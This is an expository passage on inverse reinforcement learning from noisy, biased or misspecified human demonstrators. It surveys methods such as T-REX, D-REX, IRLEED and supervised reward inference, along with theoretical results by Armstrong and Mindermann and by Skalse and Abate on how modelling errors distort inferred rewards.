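Most experiments in this field use simulated demonstrators, typically agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues compared simulated demonstrators with human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of classifier-based adversarial imitation. Two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had both human and synthetic demonstrations.

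The human recordings differed from the synthetic ones in several ways:

- People paused to think. During a pause, doing nothing is by far the most frequent action and the useful action is rare. Under Boltzmann rationality, frequent actions are valuable ones, so a learner would infer that waiting is better than acting.
- People decided for themselves when they had finished, so the demonstrations varied in length, and some ran past 200 steps. The agents always ran for exactly 200.
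- Some people stopped before the door was fully open, and some hammering demonstrations had such low scores that the researchers suspected they were failures.

These differences changed which methods worked best. Giving the classifier the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic demonstrations but made results worse with human ones. Human demonstrations also required smaller classifiers and stronger measures against overfitting.

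The best formula for turning the classifier's output D into a reward also changed, from log D − log(1 − D) for synthetic data to −log(1 − D) for human data. With an ideal classifier, the first formula penalises the policy infinitely for visiting a state that the expert never visits, while the second keeps the penalty finite. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a finite penalty helps because the agent cannot match human timing exactly. They caution against generalising from two tasks, but the results are a reason to be wary of remedies tested only on simulated noise.

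### Ranking the demonstrations

Most remedies for noise use information that the demonstrations don't contain. One option is to have someone rank the demonstrations, since a person who can't carry the cup smoothly can often still tell which of two attempts was better.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts it so that better-ranked trajectories have higher totals. The modelled probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

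exp(Σ R̂ over j) / (exp(Σ R̂ over i) + exp(Σ R̂ over j))

The method compares short excerpts rather than whole trajectories, to get thousands of training pairs from a dozen demonstrations. It then trains a new policy on the learned reward. The reward doesn't have to make any demonstration look optimal. If mediocre attempts score higher than bad ones because they spill less from the cup, the reward can favour spilling even less than the best demonstration did.

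On eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations each from partly trained agents, the new policy beat the best demonstration in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but 0 in Hero, compared with 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. The learned reward for Q\*bert extrapolated poorly, but the policy still scored 32,346, compared with 800, because it learned a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge.

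T-REX needs a ranking of the demonstrations, but the ranking can be partly wrong. On a simulated hopping robot, the method tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. Online workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations were only 63–88% accurate, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With human players as demonstrators and a correct ranking, it beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

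D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced later in 2019, produces the ranking automatically:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the resulting trajectories, with less noise counting as better.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking as in T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

Rankings also make the reward less ambiguous. Each comparison rules out some weightings of the features. Brown and colleagues prove that each random comparison would halve the remaining weightings, so seven would remove over 99% of them. This is only a rough guide, because comparisons between noise levels are not random.

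D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although each score is for the best of three training runs. It scored 973 against the demonstration's 188 on the half-cheetah, but −9.5 against 14 in Pong. The demonstrations again came from partly trained agents. The method relies on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse, rather than on a human ranking. This held in the tests, but the method can go wrong when the demonstrator has a consistent bad habit. Random actions interrupt the habit, so it is most common in the least noisy trajectories, which D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward may favour it.

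### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A learner that treats several people of unequal skill as one expert learns their average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) proves that, under its model, a policy that matches the pooled feature totals earns exactly the demonstrators' average return when each person contributes the same number of demonstrations.

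The IRLEED method assumes that demonstrator i acts on a personal version of the reward, R + eᵢ, with a personal temperature parameter βᵢ. The deviation eᵢ describes the person's accuracy, or how far their idea of the task is from the true one, and βᵢ describes their precision. The algorithm estimates the shared reward, the deviations and the precisions together. It fits each deviation to that person's behaviour and gives precise demonstrators more influence on the shared reward.

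In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better than those of maximum entropy IRL, averaged over 121 combinations of demonstrator accuracy and precision. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted precisely on a distorted reward. When they were only imprecise, both methods could do well. This suggests that ordinary IRL is fairly robust to random mistakes, and that much of IRLEED's gain came from correcting individual biases.

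Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined demonstrations from a trained agent with recordings of human Atari players, which had different colours and frame rates from the agent's demonstrations. On Q\*bert, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while the IRL algorithm it extends rose only from 8,092 to 8,182. On the simulated hopper, training on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations was still worse than training on the good ones alone.

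The added labels showing who gave each demonstration are not enough to determine the reward. The model could fit the data equally well with a shared reward of zero and a complete private reward for each person, so the practical version penalises large deviations from the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL. IRLEED also gives each person a single βᵢ, so the noise model still doesn't fit an operator who is careful at the grasp and careless near the laptop, and the deviation eᵢ has to account for the difference.

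### Learning from tasks with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without a behavioural model. They train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using recorded behaviour from many tasks whose rewards they know. One part of the network summarises a set of trajectories, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. Given behaviour from a new task, the network produces a reward function, which they use to train a new policy from scratch.

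Tests of the method used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 1,280 training tasks and, for each task, 100 demonstrations and 10,000 reward-labelled states. A score of 1 means the hand or object ended up at the goal, and 0 means it got no closer. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal without touching the object. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning and two adversarial methods, including AIRL, scored 0 or less.

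In a harder test, the demonstrating arm circled a position that was not the goal. Performance then depended heavily on the amount of labelled data:

| Training data | Reaching a goal | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

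Random noise was harder to correct than consistent error. If the arm always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to reverse the mistake, but random actions destroy information that no method can restore. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the resulting policy is as good as the available behaviour allows on average.

The method requires labelled tasks, and the full set contains 12.8 million labelled states. New demonstrators must also behave like those in the training data. The scripted arms in these experiments did so by design, but an operator using an unfamiliar controller might not. When the labelled states did not cover every state the new policy might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

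### Combining imperfect demonstrators

None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal if their strengths complement one another. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from a declared limit εₖ on how much return each demonstrator k loses compared with the best possible policy. They keep every reward R for which

max over π of J(π) − J(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

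where J is the normalised expected return under R. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set.

Suppose 20 people each know a different one of 20 shortcuts and take the long way everywhere else. At each shortcut, 19 of the 20 take the long way, so a method that favours frequent behaviour will infer that the long way is better. But a reward that made a shortcut a serious mistake would put the person who uses it over their error limit, so Kim and colleagues' method excludes that reward however many others avoid the shortcut. They prove that, with varied enough demonstrators and tight enough limits, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount.

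They tested the shortcut example on a 20 × 20 grid with 100 trajectories per demonstrator. Under the learned reward, they measured how far the truly optimal policy's return fell below the best possible return. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it has a shortfall of 0 and satisfies all the limits, but it is useless for training. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be bad.

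They also tested a language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool. The learned scoring rule scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

The method therefore needs a limit for every demonstrator as well as a bad baseline. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This monitoring requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour.

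## Demonstrators who err systematically

More demonstrations average out random slips, but not a systematic error, which pushes the same way every time. With enough data, a learner that maximises likelihood settles on the reward whose predicted behaviour comes closest to the actual behaviour:

R̂ = argmin over R of E[Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / P(a | s, R))]

where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. If the behavioural model is right, the true reward brings this quantity to zero. If the model has no room for the demonstrator's bias, a wrong reward can fit better than the true one, typically a reward under which the mistake was a sensible thing to do.

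### A temptation mistaken for a preference

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian cafe but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. They attribute this to hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its face value. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse someone's preference between two options as they draw nearer, which exponential discounting never does. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

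Suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1 per minute:

| | Discounted value of the doughnut | Discounted value of the cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| At home (shop 3 minutes away, cafe 5) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| At the shop door (cafe 2 minutes away) | 6 | 3.3 |

Alice leaves home meaning to eat at the cafe but changes her mind at the door of the doughnut shop. Suppose she goes into the shop on nine days out of ten. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and ignores the two-minute delay estimates the doughnut's advantage as log(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, when the true figure is −4. The standard error of the estimate is about 1 after 10 days and about 0.1 after 1,000 days, so more data make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. If Alice's only fault were Boltzmann noise with β = 1, she would go in on about 2% of days, and the estimate would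 settle at −4.

The mistake matters when someone reuses the learned reward. When a robot orders Alice's lunch an hour ahead, both meals are equally far off, so she wants the one from the cafe, but a robot trained on the learned reward orders doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' learner infers Alice's preferences, beliefs, noise level and discount rate together, and also considers whether she foresees her own weakness. A "naive" agent expects to keep preferring the cafe, while a "sophisticated" one knows she would give in and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. In one test, Alice chose doughnuts in two episodes and took the long way to the cafe in a third. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points)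 thought she preferred the cafe. Modelling the bias avoided the false conclusion that she preferred doughnuts, but both figures are close to 50%, and three episodes were too few to establish that she preferred the cafe.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) shows how procrastination misleads a learner. In its example, someone has nine days to write a paper. The work has a cost of 1, and finishing brings a reward R that shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. This person cares about the paper but leaves it until the last day. After six days without work, a learner that assumes the person acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would make the paper not worth the effort. When the person finally finishes, the learner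 attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of R. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to R being less than 1.

Planning only a few steps ahead has a similar effect. In a grid world that Chan and colleagues simulated, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

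### False beliefs about the environment

A demonstrator can plan perfectly and still act badly because of a false belief. In the earlier example, a slow lift has a penalty of 1, a spill has a penalty of 5 and fast lifts spill 10% of the time. An operator who wrongly believes that fast lifts spill half the time expects an average penalty of 2.5 from each one, and so lifts slowly. If the learner assumes that the operator knows the real odds, it can explain the slow lifts only with a spill penalty of at least 10, which is double the true penalty or more. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew may infer that they wanted a walk.

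In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate a person's false belief about the transition function before inferring the reward. They observe the person on tasks with known rewards and use the maximum causal entropy model to find the believed transition function that makes the recorded actions most likely. They then use this function, instead of the real one, in ordinary IRL to infer the reward of a new task.

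A single training task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also restrict the believed outcomes to those that some action could really produce. In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the reward from a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, but IRL that used the recovered beliefs learned it accurately. Inferring beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

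They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs the method recovered matched a slower version of the game. Software then replaced each input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less often. The study is good evidence that real people act on false beliefs of this kind, but it tested assistance rather than reward inference, and the belief models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters.

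The method also assumes that the beliefs stay fixed, but operators improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse two kinds of demonstrator who are still learning. In one case, the demonstrator's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy tends to zero, and in the other, the demonstrator's behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for the inferred preferences or shows that none is possible, depending on the setting and the algorithm.

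### Attitudes to risk

Many people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. Chan and colleagues model this by replacing each reward r with a felt reward, log(1 + r) for gains and −c log(1 + |r|) for losses, where c sets the degree of loss aversion. Suppose hurrying with the cup is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 5, compared with not hurrying. Hurrying gains 2.5 on average, so it is worthwhile. But with c = 2, the gain feels like 2.4 and the loss like −3.6, so the demonstrator doesn't hurry. A learner that leaves out loss aversion concludes that the loss is at least 10.

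An operator who always lifts slowly may hate spills, overestimate how likely they are, or be averse to losses in general. The slow lifts fit all three explanations, but how the robot should lift depends on which one is true. If the operator only has the odds wrong, a robot that knows the real odds should lift fast. If the operator is loss-averse, someone has to decide whether that is a mistake to correct or part of what the operator wants, and observing more lifts cannot settle the question.

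### Options the demonstrator did not have

To interpret a choice, a learner also needs to know the alternatives. If a joystick cannot rotate the robot's wrist, the operator never rotates it, and a learner unaware of this limit infers that the operator dislikes rotation. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts because of its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

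Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by whether the best option was really open to the person, and by whether the learner leaves out real options, adds unreal ones, or does both. They excluded cases in which the person does something that the learner thought impossible, since the learner can detect those and fall back on a safe policy. For each class they generated 24 cases in four grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. They measured regret against a learner that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative:

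| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the learner assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real ones missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones, plus unreal ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones missing, some unreal ones added | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones, plus unreal ones | 0.23 |
| No | Some real ones missing, some unreal ones added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the cause with a person who has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The learner's set of possible routes omits the worse route and wrongly includes shorter, safer ones. The chosen route is therefore the worst in that set, so the learner infers that the person likes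 long journeys and lava, when the person actually dislikes both.

If the learner's set includes every real option, it contains at least one that is worse than the person's choice, unless the person effectively had no choice, like the peanut shopper. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. Their evidence comes mostly from randomly generated sets of options, which they acknowledge are not realistic. In one test with a more human bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.67.

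### Inferring the bias along with the reward

An obvious remedy is to treat the demonstrator's bias as another unknown and infer it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, however much of it one observes. They set the problem up as follows:

1. A person has a reward R and a planner p, which can be any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations.
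2. The observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.
3. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation if p(R) = π.

For any reward, some planner would explain the demonstrator's policy π, such as one that produces π regardless of the reward. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy a robot follows without knowing which reward is correct, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

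The usual response to an excess of explanations is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying p to R yields π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as π, because each needs only a little extra code:

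| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every action was exactly what they wanted |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every action was the worst available |
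| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | They want nothing |

The reward in the first row is a close relative of the transcript reward log π.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If a planner p and a reward R could explain the behavior, so could the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same, and they barely lengthen the program. Someone who competently pursues a goal therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

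Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity selects against it. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so they require information that π does not contain. The conjecture may be wrong, but the result about signs does not depend on it, and a learner that cannot tell a reward from its negative is useless.

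Some people have proposed other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that including the program's running time in the measure does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but probably not mixtures of them.

This ambiguity is also harder to remove than the partial identifiability described earlier. Watching an expert use both a good and a worn gripper narrows down the reward only if the observer already knows how the expert chooses actions given a reward.

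### Accurate prediction is not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this "easy" version of the problem wide open. Although a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates them, mistakes included. To do better than the demonstrator, a machine needs a model of those mistakes that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard.

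Steinhardt and Evans show that a learner can infer the wrong reward and still predict behavior well. In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, while one that identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available, the first learner wrongly predicts that the person will continue the boring task.

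In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones, but most people would still hesitate to say that he values it. They conclude that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data of this kind.

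Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He counts driving from one place to another as narrow, but not designing a city or running a company. Carrying a cup is closer to driving, so the theorem is a smaller problem for a robot arm than for a machine that has to learn human values in general.

### What extra assumptions can do

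Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to a learner that makes assumptions about the planner in advance, which they call normative assumptions. One example is the assumption of rational choice, which Rawat and Rust find in both economics and IRL. People must also share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong.

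Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume. They simulated 12 demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal and five had biases: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and over- and underconfidence about where each move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network played the part of the planner, and they trained it in several ways:

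- To copy an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner, with no further adjustment.
- On 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, after which they used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
- On 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards, adjusting the planner and the rewards together. In one version the network started as a copy of an optimal planner, and in another it started from scratch.

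They then measured how much true reward a robot would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward. They also measured how well the learner predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls of the grid had moved:

| Learner's planner | Share of maximum reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Accuracy in predicting the optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
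| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row supports the theoretical arguments. The learner that assumed least about the planner made the best predictions, even in changed environments, but the reward it inferred was almost useless.

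Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed planner, but using a neural network as the planner also reduced the reward. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm had no model of the five biased demonstrators' biases, but it still earned between 87.5% and 98.9% with them when they were free of noise. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it earned only 8.7%.

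Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality works well without noise because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, which is almost all a robot needs to know in this task. Biases therefore did little harm in the grids, and the results are weak evidence about tasks like Alice's lunch, in which the bias changes the destination.

Knowing the rewards for some tasks helped most, but someone has to supply those rewards, and the demonstrator's bias has to be the same in the new task. Shah and colleagues call the second requirement a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

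Evidence from outside the observed behaviour could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she will, or she may want her opponent to win and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call is the same either way, but an observer who could see whether her reasoning relied on her cards or on her opponent's manner could tell which goal she had. The observer would need to know what each part of her reasoning process represented, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

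Steinhardt and Evans discuss a more accessible source of evidence about people's values: choices made after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. These may reflect values better than quick decisions do, but building a practical and safe algorithm from them remains difficult. Other researchers try to measure the biases themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does so with a planning model that accounts for the person's attention.

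### When the learner knows the bias

A demonstrator's bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In their 20 random environments, Chan and colleagues simulated Boltzmann noise and seven systematic biases, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. When the learner had the right model, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Optimism at the best strength they tested was the most informative.

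Their driving experiment shows why. A simulated driver had one of four possible rewards and needed to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them gave the learner only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats (units of information) needed to identify the reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Watching them gave the learner 0.70 nats, about half the total.

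The same behaviour can mislead a learner that has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its beliefs about the reward could end up less accurate than if it had ignored the demonstrations. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness.

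These results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose. With real people, a learner may know that a situation tends to provoke a bias without knowing whom it affected. The learner could assume a lower β in such situations, which gives every answer less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on reward models trained on human feedback, argues that this also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias. It proposes setting β for each response instead, which requires a way to tell from the response itself whether the bias affected it.

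## How far a small modelling error can distort the reward

No model of a human demonstrator is exactly right, so the usefulness of IRL depends on how much errors in the model distort the reward. If a slightly wrong model always led to a slightly wrong reward, researchers could make IRL steadily more reliable by studying people more closely. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that this condition roughly holds. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and again in 2024, conclude that even a tiny error can ruin the inference. Both groups have proofs that are consistent with each other, but they disagree about which assumptions are realistic.

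### Defining robustness

Call the learner's assumed behavioural model f and the demonstrator's real one g. Each turns a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner knows the policy g(R) exactly and settles on a reward R̂ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if R̂ is within a distance ε of R for every R. To exclude odd cases, they also require that the learner stay within ε when its model is correct, and that the demonstrator never behave in a way that f rules out, because then no R̂ would exist. The distance is usually the STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

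For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, this definition means that the model tolerates g if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the real one. Someone who worries slightly too much about spills, but is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, meets this condition. Alice, who goes into the doughnut shop nine days out of ten, does not, because her behaviour fits the Boltzmann model only with a reward that favours doughnuts. The condition is hard to check for a real person because it covers every reward the person might have had, so Skalse and Abate went on to study particular kinds of error.

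### Which errors each model tolerates

Their 2023 paper judges a learned reward by two all-or-nothing standards instead of by its distance from the true reward. One standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the other requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
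|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any, if the behaviour fits the model for some reward with the same optimal policies | Only a wrong α |

Under the optimality model, the learner treats the actions that the demonstrator uses in each state as the best ones. If they differ from the truly best actions in even one state, the learner infers a reward with different optimal policies. Even from a perfect demonstrator, the learner cannot recover the full ranking of policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

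Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes the learned reward much less sensitive to modelling errors. Suppose routes A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the demonstrator takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, perhaps because B is unfamiliar. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is better than B by log 6, or about 1.8, and better than C by log 2, or about 0.7. A robot trained on this reward correctly takes A, but if A closes, it takes C, the worst route.

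The remote operator who was careful at the grasp and careless near the laptop led the learner into the same kind of mistake.

A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can fail even the weaker test. For example, a traveller who avoids tight connections may usually take the direct train even though the other route has a higher expected return. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the direct train has the higher return.

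### Nearly identical behaviour from opposite rewards

A learner's model can predict policies that are always close to the real ones and still lead it to infer a reward that is far from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement, for any reward-distance threshold ε below 1 and any size of perturbation. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward's numbers cause only small changes in the policy, as in both the Boltzmann and the maximum causal entropy models.

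The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between two actions. With β = 1, someone who values one action 0.01 above another picks it 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if the preference were reversed. The two rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1, but the policies differ by only half a percentage point, so a tiny bias can make one reward look like the other. Limited data cause the same problem, because it would take about 160,000 observed choices for the difference between 50.25% and 50% to reach two standard errors.

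Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which few demonstrators are likely to have. Requiring every reward to have a fixed size doesn't solve the problem. A reward can still consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which makes its values large without affecting behaviour, plus a tiny remainder that contains the actual preference.

Setting a minimum strength for the preference would work better. If the better action is always worth at least 1 more than the alternative, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 picks it at least 73% of the time, and a bias would have to shift that rate by at least 23 percentage points to reverse the inferred order.

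A small modelling error can also cause a large error in the reward when preferences are very strong. Someone with β = 1 and rewards of 100, 50 and 0 for three routes almost never takes either of the last two, so swapping their rewards barely changes the behaviour. In a finite environment, excluding both extremes ensures that a sufficiently small perturbation causes only a small error. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to learning from a demonstrator with clear but moderate preferences.

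### A slightly wrong discount factor

The discount factor is a more practical worry, because engineers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot be sure of finding the right optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly correct value would still give a similar reward, but proved a year later that it might not.

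Their example has three states. An agent starts in s₀ and has to reach s₂. It can go straight there for a reward of 1, or take a detour through s₁. To put numbers on it, let the detour earn 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Now change the reward by adding 0.99x to the first step of the detour and subtracting x from the second. This is potential shaping, with a potential of x at s₁. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour's return is

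0.99x + 0.99(1 − x) = 0.99

whatever x is. At 0.95, it is

0.99x + 0.95(1 − x) = 0.95 + 0.04x

With x = 10, the returns are:

| Discount factor | Straight to s₂ | Detour, original reward | Detour, altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

A demonstrator whose discount factor is 0.99 behaves identically under the two rewards. Suppose the learner assumes 0.95, both when it infers the reward and when it trains the robot. At 0.95, the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The learner observes the same behaviour in both cases, so it infers the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of the two.

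If we instead judge the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99, the problem is in the learner's model. Rewards that are equivalent at 0.95 can rank the routes in opposite orders at 0.99, and the learner has no way to choose between those rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens in every environment where actions make a difference, and for any two different discount factors, however close. The learned reward therefore can't be guaranteed to lie within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward. The result covers all three standard behavioural models and any other model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which probably includes most models with exponential discounting. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

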